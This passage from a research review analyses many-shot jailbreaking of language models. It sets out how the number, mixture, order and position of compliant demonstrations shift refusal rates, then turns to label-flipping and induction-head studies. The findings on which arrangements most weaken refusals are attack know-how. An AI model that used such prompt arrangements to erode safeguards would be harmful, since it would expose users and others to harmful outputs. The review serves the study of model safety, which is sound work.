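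Prompts with more examples are also usually longer. Kim, Lee and colleagues compared prompts of equal length with different numbers of demonstrations and found that compliance depended mainly on length. In some ranges, more demonstrations even lowered the compliance rate. The prompts included an instruction meant to weaken refusals, so these results may not apply to demonstrations alone. But if long prompts weaken refusals by themselves, some of the change over a long run of examples comes from length rather than from the evidence in the examples.

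### Capped or uncapped?

For the models they tested, Anil and colleagues' results rule out the simplest capped predictions, that additional examples have no effect after the first or second. On Claude 2.0, 256 examples worked where five did not, and the NLL kept falling well past the first few examples.

The shape of the decline allows a finer comparison between the uncapped predictions. Once the demonstrated answer is very likely, its NLL is almost equal to the odds against it. Under naive counting, each additional example then divides the NLL by a constant factor, which is 2 at a weight of 0.69.

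In Ban and Koren's unbounded case, if a rational reader starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 for compliance, the odds against it after n examples are 1,000 to (2n + 1). Halving those odds takes about twice as many examples, rather than one more. Her NLL therefore follows a power law with an exponent of 1 for long runs.

On the personality questions, the results for all five models tested by Anil and colleagues followed a straight line on logarithmic axes once there were enough examples. Taken at face value, this fits rational herding with unbounded signals better than naive counting, because the line implies that each example has less effect than the one before. But many other processes would produce the same line, and the rational account also predicts that the order of the examples matters a lot, which these experiments did not test.

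The line is also an average, and averages can create the appearance of declining weight. Suppose a model faces ten requests with crossover points at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 examples, and switches abruptly from refusing to complying at each. Its overall compliance rate rises by ten percentage points every time the run doubles:

| Demonstrations | Requests with compliance | Further examples needed for the next one |
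|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 10 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 of 10 | 8 |
| 64 | 7 of 10 | 64 |
| 256 | 9 of 10 | 256 |
| 512 | 10 of 10 | none |

The curve averaged over requests is smooth, and later examples seem to count for less and less, but neither pattern appears on any single request. Similarly, the average NLL can follow a power law even if the NLL on each request falls exponentially, as naive counting implies for long runs, when the rates differ between requests.

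According to *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), one example was enough to make GPT-5.4 comply with some harmful requests, while others needed five. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits averages of a model's behaviour better than the raw data. A fair test of naive counting would track the log-odds of compliance for each request separately over a long run of examples.

The resistant models raise the opposite problem, because a flat compliance rate looks like a cap even when there isn't one. If GPT-5.5's log-odds of giving reckless advice rose from -14 to -8 over eight examples, the chance would still be about one in 3,000, and Liu and colleagues would have seen no effect. Many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities needed to check this. Anyone can compute them for GPT-OSS-20B, since OpenAI has published its weights, but Dai and Patel measured only refusals.

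## Experiments with mixed and reordered examples

When every demonstration pairs a harmful request with a helpful reply, the examples are consistent with an assistant that helps with harmful requests in particular, but also with one that does whatever anyone asks. Dai and Patel tried to distinguish between the two by adding harmless demonstrations, in which the assistant answers an ordinary question. They also changed the order of the examples, which can determine the outcome in a cascade but makes no difference if evidence just adds up.

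### What harmless examples do

Dai and Patel set out three hypotheses. Under the total-count hypothesis, only the number of compliant replies matters, whatever the requests were. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only compliant replies to harmful requests matter. Under the joint-count hypothesis, compliant replies to harmful and harmless requests both matter, but not equally, and harmless examples may raise compliance with harmful requests (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

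The log-odds arithmetic seems to favour the harmful-count hypothesis. An assistant would explain how to prune roses whether it complies with harmful requests or refuses them, so an example of it doing so should have a weight of about zero.

To test the total-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel held the number of examples at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 and varied the share that were harmful from none to all. If only the total mattered, compliance would not change with the harmful share. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Olmo 3.1 32B, it generally rose with the harmful share, and the differences were statistically significant at every total. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied, whatever the mixture, but its rates still differed significantly at four of the six totals. Dai and Patel therefore reject the hypothesis for all four models. The evidence is weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, because its differences were not significant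 at any total with another set of harmless examples.

They then fixed the number of harmful examples (h) at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of harmless ones (b), and fitted the equation

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(h + 1) + β₂ log(b + 1)

If β₂ is zero, harmless examples have no effect. A negative value means dilution and a positive one means amplification. The last column of the table converts each fitted value into the effect of adding 32 harmless examples.

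| Model | β₂ | Change in the odds of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | -0.20 | down 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | -0.18 | down 46% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | -0.01 (not significant) | down 4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.03 | up 12% |

Olmo behaves as the harmful-count hypothesis predicts, and the effect in GPT-OSS-20B is too small to matter much. In Gemma and Llama, however, harmless examples clearly counteract the harmful ones. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no examples. With 32 of each, it complied 7 points more often than with no examples, and with 48 harmful and 16 harmless, it complied 17 points more often.

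The equation assumes that each added example has less weight than the one before, so it can't show whether the weight is constant. On a logarithmic scale, going from 15 harmless examples to 31 has the same effect as going from none to one. Ban and Koren's unbounded case implies nearly the same curve, but here the curve was chosen in advance, so it isn't a finding.

The set-up is unlikely to explain the dilution. In these tests the harmless examples came first, so adding more of them didn't move the harmful ones further from the final request. Prompt length is also an unlikely cause, since Kim, Lee and colleagues found that longer prompts went with more compliance, not less. The choice of harmless examples made little difference either. Dai and Patel tried general conversation, requests that sound unsafe but aren't, and harmful requests that another model had reworded into safe ones, and the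 three susceptible models showed the same trends with each. The models apparently respond to whether a request is harmful, and much less to its topic or style.

Variety among the harmful examples also matters. Anil and colleagues found that examples from one narrow topic were less effective at overriding safety behaviour on other topics than varied examples were.

### Ordinary requests as evidence

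Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant. This fits the log-odds arithmetic if the requests count as evidence along with the replies. Suppose that half of the requests are harmful in conversations where the assistant complies with such requests, and 5% are harmful in other conversations. A harmless request then has a probability of 50% in the first kind and 95% in the second, so it has a weight of -0.64 however the assistant replies. The measured effect in Llama was far smaller, with 32 harmless examples together lowering the log-odds by about 0.62, roughly as much as a single one would in this illustration.

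Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found a similar effect without any harmful examples. They had seven models, working as agents with tools such as email or banking software, complete up to 20 ordinary tasks before receiving a harmful request. All seven became safer. Llama 3.1 8B handled 5.7% of the harmful requests safely at the start of a session, 38.8% after one ordinary task and 57.8% after 20. The other models improved by 9 to 38 percentage points.

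The requests seem to account for more of the safety gain than the replies. Compared with a history of empty turns, adding only the requests raised safety by 17 points on average, while adding only the agents' replies raised it by 8. But empty turns alone also made several models safer, which is hard to explain as a response to evidence about the conversation. Sun and colleagues think a longer history brings out the cautious character the model learned for agent work.

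*Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that chat models refused unsafe requests more often as ordinary dialogue went on, including when they were playing an assigned character.

### How preference training changes the effect

Dai and Patel repeated the test on versions of Olmo from earlier training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.09, so 32 harmless examples raised the odds of harmful compliance by about 38%. After DPO, it was -0.01 and no longer distinguishable from zero. Reinforcement learning then lowered compliance overall but left β₂ unchanged.

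A plausible explanation is that supervised fine-tuning left refusal tied to a general willingness to help, so a conversation full of helpful answers weakened it. DPO trains on pairs of replies to the same request, which may have taught the model to separate refusal from that willingness. Dai and Patel do not settle whether anything inside the model changed in this way, and the evidence comes from a single model.

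The result still complicates the account of what each training stage does. When Latif and colleagues tested the smaller Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the drop in unsafe replies to bare requests, and DPO appeared to add nothing. But bare requests contain no examples, so they can't be used to measure a change in how much examples count. In the equation's terms, supervised fine-tuning seems to have supplied most of the prior, while DPO removed the weight of harmless examples. This doesn't show that DPO also reduced the weight of harmful ones.

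### Late examples count most

To test the effect of order, Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in five ways. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, next to the final request. It was lower when the two kinds alternated or were in random order, and lowest, by nearly the same amount, when the harmful examples came first or in the middle. The gap between the highest and lowest compliance was 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in Olmo. Order hardly affected GPT-OSS-20B.

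With only 16 harmful examples among 64, the effect was even stronger in Gemma. It complied with 51.1% of the requests when the harmful examples came last and with 22% to 32% in the other orders. With no examples it complied with 22.4%, so in some orders the 16 harmful examples had almost no effect. There were exceptions. With the same mixture, Llama complied slightly more often when the harmful examples came first (19.7%) than when the order was random (15.8%). With 48 harmful examples, Gemma complied more often when the two kinds alternated (72.5%) than when the harmful ones came last (68.3%).

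Cascade theory predicts the opposite, because the first few choices determine what everyone else chooses. If harmless examples counted as choices against compliance, putting the harmful ones first should produce the most compliance, yet it produced close to the least. If harmless examples counted for nothing, order should make no difference in a cascade. Naive counting predicts no difference in either case. Late choices do have more influence in Ban and Koren's unbounded case, but only because someone who breaks with a crowd must have had a strong reason. That explanation doesn't apply here, because an assistant that answers a gardening question after 32 harmful ones isn't departing from its earlier answers.

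A model that gradually discounts older examples fits much better. Gupta and colleagues needed such a discount to explain predictions about coin flips. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, extended the test to rolls of a loaded die and to numbers drawn from a bell curve, again with a sudden change halfway through. In the case of two rival hypotheses, their rule is

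new log-odds = γ × old log-odds + weight of the latest example

where a discount factor γ of 1 means perfect memory. The best-fitting γ was below 1 for every model and task, and it was lower in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

The next table applies this rule to four of Dai and Patel's orders, with a weight of 1 for each harmful example and 0 for each harmless one. The two lower values of γ are the ones Gupta and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training.

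| Position of the 32 harmful examples | γ = 1 | γ = 0.88 | γ = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 32 | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| Alternating with harmless ones | 32 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 32 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| First | 32 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The predicted ranking matches the observed one. The rule also explains why the first and middle positions gave such similar results, because little of the evidence remains in either case.

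These values of γ can't apply to long runs of demonstrations, though. At 0.88, even an endless run never counts for more than 8.3 fresh examples, and a run of about 31 is already within 2% of that limit. Anil and colleagues found effects that kept growing well beyond 31 demonstrations. Either models discount old demonstrations much more slowly than old coin flips, or the trained disposition fades along with the old examples.

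If the disposition does not fade, forgetting could limit the total effect of the examples. With γ at 0.88 and a weight of 0.69 per example, the total never exceeds 5.8, too little to overcome prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against compliance. An experimenter who looked only at the length of the run might mistake this for a rational cascade. The order of the examples distinguishes the two, because a cascade depends on the first examples, which would no longer count under forgetting.

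Giving less weight to older evidence can be sensible, as it is with a coin whose bias may have changed. A reader who thinks an assistant's character can change during a conversation should rely mostly on its recent replies.

### Where the recency bias might come from

Some of the bias may come from how transformers retrieve examples. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced this process in three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The models labelled sentences with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. They retrieved examples using attention heads, components that carry information from one point in the text to another. Some heads attach the meaning of each sentence to the label after it, and others look up the labels whose sentences resemble the new one.

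In Qwen3-4B, about two dozen further heads suppress whichever label appeared most recently. When Gao and Gao disabled them, the model became biased towards that label. The model therefore seems to favour recent examples by default, and these heads counteract that bias. A model whose heads only partly counteracted it would show the kind of order effect that Dai and Patel found, although labelling sentences is very different from deciding whether to refuse.

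Gao and Gao also found that each look-up head gave a roughly fixed total amount of attention to the matching examples, so adding more of them left less for each. This could be one reason later additions to a run have less effect, and it doesn't depend on suspicion about copying or common authorship.

Models don't always favour recent text. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) found that models answering from a passage of 50 sentences made less use of the later ones. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites an earlier finding that ChatGPT favoured the labels listed first. By contrast, in *SMMILE* (2025), a set of medical questions with images, models performed better when the most relevant example came last. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the task, so the only evidence of a recency bias in compliance with harmful requests comes from Dai and Patel's three susceptible models.

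### Refusal as an override

Dai and Patel also began the example replies with a fixed opening, either a neutral label or a phrase of agreement, and checked whether the models copied it. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, Llama began 86.9% of its refusals with the neutral label and 51.5% with the phrase of agreement. Gemma used the phrase of agreement in 52.1% of its compliant replies but in only 0.1% of its refusals.

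They conclude that refusal works differently in the two models. In Llama, whether to comply and how to format the reply look like separate decisions. In Gemma, refusal seems to override everything else in the prompt, so when the model refuses, it also drops the format.

The evidence for an override is weaker than these percentages suggest. A refusal that opens by agreeing to help contradicts itself, so Gemma may have avoided that phrase because it made no sense there. The neutral label is a fairer test, but Gemma rarely copied it at all (0.3% to 2.9% overall across the mixtures), so its absence from refusals is weak evidence.

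Even if Gemma has an override, the examples still influence whether it activates. Gemma's compliance varied more with the order of the examples than any other model's did. GPT-OSS-20B also drops the demonstrated format when it refuses, but unlike Gemma, it barely responded to the examples. An override might explain the format of a refusal, but it does not predict how many examples are needed to prevent one.

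### Examples that show a refusal

A diner who chooses the other restaurant corresponds to a demonstration in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. A harmless demonstration is closer to someone who walks past both restaurants on the way to a bakery, whose choice is not evidence about either.

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Same Request, Different Boundary*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, 50 cybersecurity questions that could serve legitimate or malicious purposes. Before some requests they inserted an invented history in which the assistant had twice refused, or twice accepted, the same request.

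| History | Full compliance | Change in log-odds from no history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | |
| Two refusals | 57.8% | -0.80 |
| Two acceptances | 81.0% | +0.34 |

The refusals had more than twice the effect of the acceptances. This imbalance resembles the market with fake customers, where a decision not to buy outweighs several purchases, but ordinary Bayesian weights can also produce it. Suppose a permissive assistant accepts such requests 95% of the time and a cautious one accepts them 60% of the time. An acceptance then has a weight of 0.46 in favour of the permissive assistant, and a refusal has a weight of 2.08 against it, because permissive assistants rarely refuse. The averages may also understate the effect of acceptances, since they can't raise compliance on requests that a model already answers every time.

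In a smaller test with 20 requests, compliance was 41.9% after refusals, 67.5% after the assistant had accepted an unrelated task and 76.9% after it had accepted the same request. Yang and colleagues conclude that acceptance affects compliance even across tasks. However, the gap between the first two figures might exist only because the refusals lowered compliance. Refusals did not suppress help in general, as the models still complied fully with 397 of 400 clearly benign requests after a refusal.

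An earlier refusal doesn't always make a later one more likely. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, used refusals that the models had produced themselves. The final request asked for a negative opinion about a real institution. Models often decline such requests, though they aren't harmful in the way a request for a weapon is. An earlier refusal on an unrelated topic lowered compliance significantly in five of nine models, but raised it by 16.8 points in Claude Opus 5 and by 10.7 in Opus 4.5.

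Jordan also found that a single harmless question beforehand lowered compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. Comparing compliance after a refusal with compliance with no history therefore mixes the effect of the refusal with the effect of having any earlier turn. Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time with no history, 10.8% after a harmless question and about 46% after an unrelated refusal. Compliance was thus about 35 points higher after the refusal than after the harmless question, although part of that difference may be due to the change of topic.

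Long runs of refusal examples can also make a model less safe. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* proposed such examples as a defence in 2023, and Sun and colleagues tested 20 of them on their agents. The share of requests handled safely rose to between 90% and 99% on their own set of harmful requests. On another set, AgentHarm, it rose for five of the seven models but fell from 63% to 22% for Qwen3 30B, so not every refusal example makes a model more likely to refuse.

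Each of these histories contains only refusals or only acceptances of harmful requests, so none of the experiments shows how one refusal affects a run of compliant examples. Moving a refusal from the beginning of the run to the end would do little to distinguish rational herding from plain forgetting, because both predict that it has more effect at the end.

A better test would keep the refusal last and vary the number of compliant examples before it. It would compare each run with the same run ending in a harmless example instead of the refusal, so that the older examples fade equally in both. With naive counting, the refusal has the same weight however long the run is, with or without forgetting. In Ban and Koren's unbounded case, a refusal after n compliant examples has a likelihood ratio of 4n + 3 against compliance. The table shows how far the refusal would lower the log-odds of compliance.

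| Compliant examples before the refusal | Naive counting | Rational, unbounded signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 32 | 1.1 | 4.9 |

Llama, Gemma and Olmo all have publicly available weights, so researchers could measure this shift directly.

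## Harmless tasks where examples contradict what the model knows

It is hard to use refusal to measure how a model weighs examples against what it already expects. Refusal varies in strength from request to request, judges disagree about what counts as compliance, and post-training may change both what the model expects and how much weight it gives the examples. Label-flipping tasks avoid most of these problems. In a typical one, the prompt lists film reviews, with every favourable review labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one labelled "positive". The model then labels a new review.

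The prior in these tasks is ordinary knowledge, such as what "positive" means, which models learn from pretraining text. Researchers can measure how reliably a model applies this knowledge by asking for labels without examples. The in-context examples all contradict it, and no safety training bears on the answer. If a model normally labels 80% of reviews correctly, it will still score 80% if it ignores the examples, 50% if it guesses and 20% if it reverses every answer it would normally give.

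### Reversed labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models 16 examples of each label and reversed the labels on a growing share of the examples. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with every label correct and 22.5% with every label reversed, so it mostly followed the examples. Smaller models changed little, and even the largest of the original GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing. A follow-up, *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024), also found that contradictory examples affected larger models more, in both base and chat versions. Larger models have presumably learned the labels' meanings better, which by itself should make them less affected, but the weight they gave each example apparently increased even more with size.

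Instruction tuning, an early form of post-training on tasks phrased as instructions, made Google's PaLM models resist reversed labels. The base models' accuracy fell as low as 31%, but the tuned versions never fell below guessing. The tuned models still learned from examples at least as well as before. With the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", the smallest one beat its base version by 9.6 percentage points. Wei and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthened the models' ability to learn from examples, but strengthened their reliance on prior knowledge more. Instruction tuning doesn't always have this effect, since text-davinci-002, which followed reversed labels, was also instruction-tuned. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further fine-tuning on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow reversed labels,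 although the training data contained none.

The evidence on small models looks contradictory. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight examples and concluded that they cannot learn a reversed rule. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. However, this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible, so even a model that had learned the reversed rule perfectly would score zero.

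The paper also reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 90.4% of short film reviews correctly without examples. After eight examples with reversed labels, it labelled 47.4% correctly and gave the reversed label for the other 52.6%. If these averages applied to a single review, the log-odds of the reversed label would have risen by about 0.29 per example, from -2.2 to 0.1, which is very close to the crossover point.

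An even split could also come from guessing, which is easier to detect on tasks with more than two labels. When Krishna Kumar swapped the labels of four news topics, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 43.9%. Only 20.8% of the answers followed the swapped labels, less than the 25% expected from guessing, and about 35% matched neither rule, so the examples mostly confused the model. But on one task, spotting duplicate questions, reversed examples raised accuracy from 40.6% to 71.6%. The model must have learned something useful from them other than the reversed rule, perhaps just what kind of answer the task required.

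Models show clearer signs of learning when they are given more examples. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, up to 40 examples with swapped labels. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the swapped label about twice as often after 40 examples as it had with none. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, gave seven models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters between 4 and 32 examples. All seven followed the swapped rule more often than they had with no examples, but this doesn't show that they followed it most of the time.

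Even many examples may also fail to fully override what a model learned in pretraining. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) tested Llama and Falcon models of up to 70 billion parameters, with anywhere from no examples to as many as the prompt could hold. When the labels contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining, performance levelled off before the models fully adopted the new rule. Extra instructions helped but did not solve the problem. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) still found that models had severe difficulty with reversed yes-or-no answers on a navigation puzzle, where fine-tuning worked much better than examples in the prompt.

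A cap on the total evidence would produce a plateau like this, whereas Anil and colleagues found a steady rise for harmful replies. The plateau need not come from anything like a rational cascade, because forgetting old examples also limits the total. Kossen and colleagues also found that examples near the question counted for more than distant ones.

### Copied labels

A model can also pick up the labels in a prompt without learning a rule that connects them to the inputs. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, had six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters name animals from short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks". With eight examples and balanced labels, the models named 51% to 86% of the dogs correctly. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", no model got more than 12% right, and four got none.

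A reader who applied Bayes' rule might do the same, since eight identical labels suggest that the answer is always "cat". A single "dog" label rules out that hypothesis, however many "cat" labels accompany it. This would explain why Qwen3-8B named 42% of the dogs correctly with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", but none when all eight labels were "cat".

The position of the exception also mattered. A correctly labelled dog at the end of the list raised accuracy on dogs from 0% to 100%, but the same example at the start had no effect. Naive counting predicts that position makes no difference. Rational herding with unbounded signals predicts that a late exception can outweigh all the earlier examples, but a model that copied the latest label would also have labelled every dog correctly.

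Liu then replaced the labels with five meaningless words, including "foo" and "vex", in random order. Four models gave these words 42% to 67% of the total probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu considers this inconsistent with Bayesian accounts, because random nonsense doesn't suggest any coherent task. That argument seems weak, because eight labels from the same small set are good evidence that the next one will come from it too, even if the descriptions don't predict which one.

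### Examples that agree with the evidence

Vision-language models answer questions about images, but they often rely on what is usual instead of what is in the picture. For example, a model may answer "two" when asked how many legs are visible on a peacock with three. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tried to correct these errors with up to 32 examples, in models of 2 to 235 billion parameters. For the leg question, each example showed either a normal or an altered animal and gave the correct number of visible legs. The examples with altered animals therefore contradicted what the model had learned but matched the image, whereas a reversed label contradicts the review next to it.

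Sixteen examples raised the largest model's accuracy on altered images by 27.2 percentage points, averaged over five tasks, and its accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9. For the 32-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose by 15.1 points on altered images and fell by 1.6 on ordinary ones. If the examples had taught only the answer format, they should have helped with both kinds of image. On altered animals, Gemma-4 31B counted the legs correctly 21.3% of the time without examples and 70.1% with 16. The gains were smaller and less selective in models with 4 or 8 billion parameters.

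The examples did not give the models new abilities. When they had to count 8 to 16 plain shapes, the gains were erratic, and accuracy fell for some numbers. The experiment also reproduced the earlier finding that larger models are more affected by examples that contradict what they know. After 32 examples with randomly shuffled labels, the largest model's accuracy on simple images dropped from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell only from 63.7% to 63.4%.

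### Why these results are compatible

These studies measure different processes. A model can copy a set of labels just by finding which words appear in the answer position, but to learn a new rule it has to connect kinds of input with labels. Reversed labels use the usual words, so copying the set doesn't help, and the connection the model has to learn contradicts nearly all the text it has read. Choosing between known tasks is easier. A vision-language model can already recall how many legs a peacock has and count the legs in a picture, so the examples only have to show which one to do.

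| Study | Models | Examples | Main process | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna Kumar | 1 to 12 billion parameters | 1 to 8 | Learning a reversed rule | Even split on film reviews at 8 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Wang, Tse and Zhu | 1 to 1.5 billion | 4 to 32 | Learning a swapped rule | All seven move towards it |
| Kossen and colleagues | Up to 70 billion | None to the prompt's limit | Learning a rule against the prior | Improves, then levels off |
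| Liu | 0.8 to 8 billion | 8 | Copying labels | At most 12% of dogs right after eight "cat" labels |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 to 235 billion | 0 to 32 | Choosing between known tasks | Up 27.2 points on altered images at 16 (largest model) |

Models can learn a new rule from examples when it doesn't conflict with one they have already learned. Kossen and colleagues had Llama 2 identify which of two researchers wrote each of a series of private messages. The messages were not in any training data, yet the model did better than chance and improved with more examples.

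Each process has its own prior and weight per example in the log-odds arithmetic, so a crossover point measured for one is weak evidence about the others, even in the same model.

### Induction heads, true and false

The best-known account of how models copy from a prompt involves induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate them with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". At the first "sat", an attention head in an early layer records that the preceding word was "cat". When the text reaches "cat" again, an induction head in a later layer finds the position with that record and copies its word, "sat", which makes "sat" more likely to come next. The process needs two layers because the first "sat" and the second "cat" initially share no information, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025)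 explains.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that a looser version, which matches similar text instead of identical text, accounts for most in-context learning. Given a glowing review, the model would then retrieve the label that followed an earlier glowing review. Their evidence is causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones.

With reversed labels, this kind of retrieval produces the wrong answer. Halawi and colleagues looked for this effect by applying GPT-J's final read-out step to its middle layers, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. Accuracy was similar with correct and reversed labels up to about layer 13, then rose with correct labels and fell with reversed ones. Switching off all the attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy with reversed labels from 37.4% to 47.6%, compared with 65.5% for the intact model with correct labels. The same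 treatment helped less in GPT2-XL (42.0% to 46.1%) and not at all in GPT-NeoX (45.2% to 44.4%).

Halawi and colleagues then searched for the attention heads responsible, using a toy task that labelled vegetables "sport". They picked the five heads in GPT-J that attended most strongly to the labels of earlier items from the same class as the new one. For "beet", these heads attended to the "sport" after "tomato" and "garlic" and made "sport" more likely. Removing these "false induction heads" closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped examples across 14 other datasets, while removing five random heads had little effect.

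Liu found a similar sequence in Llama-3.2-1B after eight "cat" labels. The middle layers favoured "dog" for nearly every dog, and the last few layers reversed this. Liu argues that no Bayesian calculation would produce the correct answer and then discard it. But a person told to swap two labels would also need to work out the ordinary answer first, so the correct answer could appear in the middle layers even if the model had learned the prompt's convention.

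Copying and rule-learning also seem to depend partly on different heads. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, scored each head in Llama-3-8B on how much it promoted the possible labels as a group and how much it promoted the correct label over the others. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked in about the top 20% on the first score but only the top 50% on the second. In that model, induction heads mainly help identify the possible labels.

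### Hiding parts of the image

In the vision-language study, Wang and colleagues intervened on the image instead of on attention heads. They used probes to translate the model's internal representation of each image patch into words. In the peacock picture, patches that translate as "peacock" support the usual answer, while patches that translate as "leg" support the correct one. After 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 32B's attention to each peacock-type patch fell by 0.0029 on average, and its attention to each leg-type patch rose by 0.0012. An even spread of attention over the image would give each patch 0.0039.

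They then hid the peacock-type patches while the model produced its answer. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL 32B counted legs correctly across normal and altered animals combined.

| Condition | Correct counts |
|---|---|
| No examples | 32.1% |
| No examples, random patches hidden | 28.2% |
| No examples, peacock-type patches hidden | 46.3% |
| 16 examples | 54.4% |
| 16 examples, leg-type patches hidden | 24.3% |

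Hiding the misleading patches raised accuracy by more than half as much as the examples did, and Gemma-4 31B showed a similar pattern. The peacock-type patches therefore cause some of the errors, and the model needs the leg-type patches to benefit from the examples. The experiment doesn't identify which heads shift the attention. It also doesn't prove that the examples work by reducing the influence of the misleading patches, since two interventions can raise accuracy in different ways.

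### What removing a component can show

Ablating, or removing, a component means replacing its output with zeros or with its average output. If the behaviour changes, the component contributed to it under those conditions. But zeros can themselves damage the network's behaviour by putting it into states that never occur in normal use. Halawi and colleagues used zeros and name this as a limitation. Removing their five heads also still leaves about 60% of the gap.

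A failure to find an effect is also hard to interpret, because other components may take over. Liu ran Pythia-1B on a prompt with balanced labels, recorded the outputs of its attention heads and inserted some of them into a run with eight "cat" labels. Inserting the outputs of four of the 128 heads was enough to correct the answer, restoring 87.6% of the lost probability of "dog". Yet the error did not depend on any one head. Zeroing the heads that seemed to promote "cat" most did not reduce it, and lowered accuracy with balanced labels.

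Overlapping roles can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making one role look more important than it is. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that in Llama-3-8B, blocking only the look-back pattern in 1% of the induction heads did about as much harm as removing those heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that results like this may come from heads with a second role. Some heads produce a "function vector", a compact code for the whole task, which can make the model perform the task when added to a prompt without examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads but sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads.

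Which heads mattered more also depended on the measure. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for how much better a model predicts ordinary text late in a passage than early in it, but function-vector heads mattered more for accuracy after ten examples of a task.

### From labels to refusals

When examples reverse the labels in a sentiment task, a model can still represent a review as favourable while answering "negative", because the examples have set a convention for the answer. But if a model helps with a harmful request, it has done the harmful thing even if it represents the request as harmful.

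Of the three processes, choosing between known tasks is the closest match to a run of compliant demonstrations. A post-trained model can already write both a refusal and a helpful answer, so the examples only need to indicate which one to write. Bigelow and colleagues found that reversing the labels of financial news took substantially more examples than bringing out a malign personality. A model's slowness to adopt reversed labels is therefore a poor reason to expect its refusals to hold. The vision-language results, on the other hand, may overstate how easily examples override refusals. The image itself supported the answer that the examples favoured, and those models had not been trained to insist on the usual number of legs, whereas post-training directly opposes compliance with harmful requests.

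Copying probably affects the wording of a reply more than the decision to comply. When Liu used labels such as "very positive", the models began their answers with "very" whether the examples were all positive, all negative or balanced. When all the examples had the same label, the second word of the answer usually matched it too. Dai and Patel similarly found that Llama copied an opening phrase of agreement into about half of its refusals.

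The findings about attention heads are the least certain to carry over to refusal. False induction heads copy a label that already appears in the prompt, but a helpful answer to a new request consists mostly of words that aren't in the demonstrations. Heads would have to copy something more abstract, such as a tendency to help. Function vectors are a plausible candidate because they represent a task without its specific words, but none of these studies looked for one that controls refusal.

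Most of the work on heads also used base models and plain text. Liu tested two instruction-tuned models as well. In plain text, a run of identical labels lowered their accuracy by 52 to 87 points. In chat format, with the usual user and assistant markers, the drop shrank to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the effect reversed in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

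## Experiments in which models see what others chose

In-context demonstrations are only analogous to a crowd. Several research groups have tested more directly whether models follow a crowd, by giving them some information of their own and showing them what earlier participants chose. The questions are about asset prices, songs and multiple-choice tests, so safety training doesn't favour any of the answers. Models ignore a crowd they should follow in some experiments, and follow one much more readily than people do in others.

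### Traders who ignore the crowd

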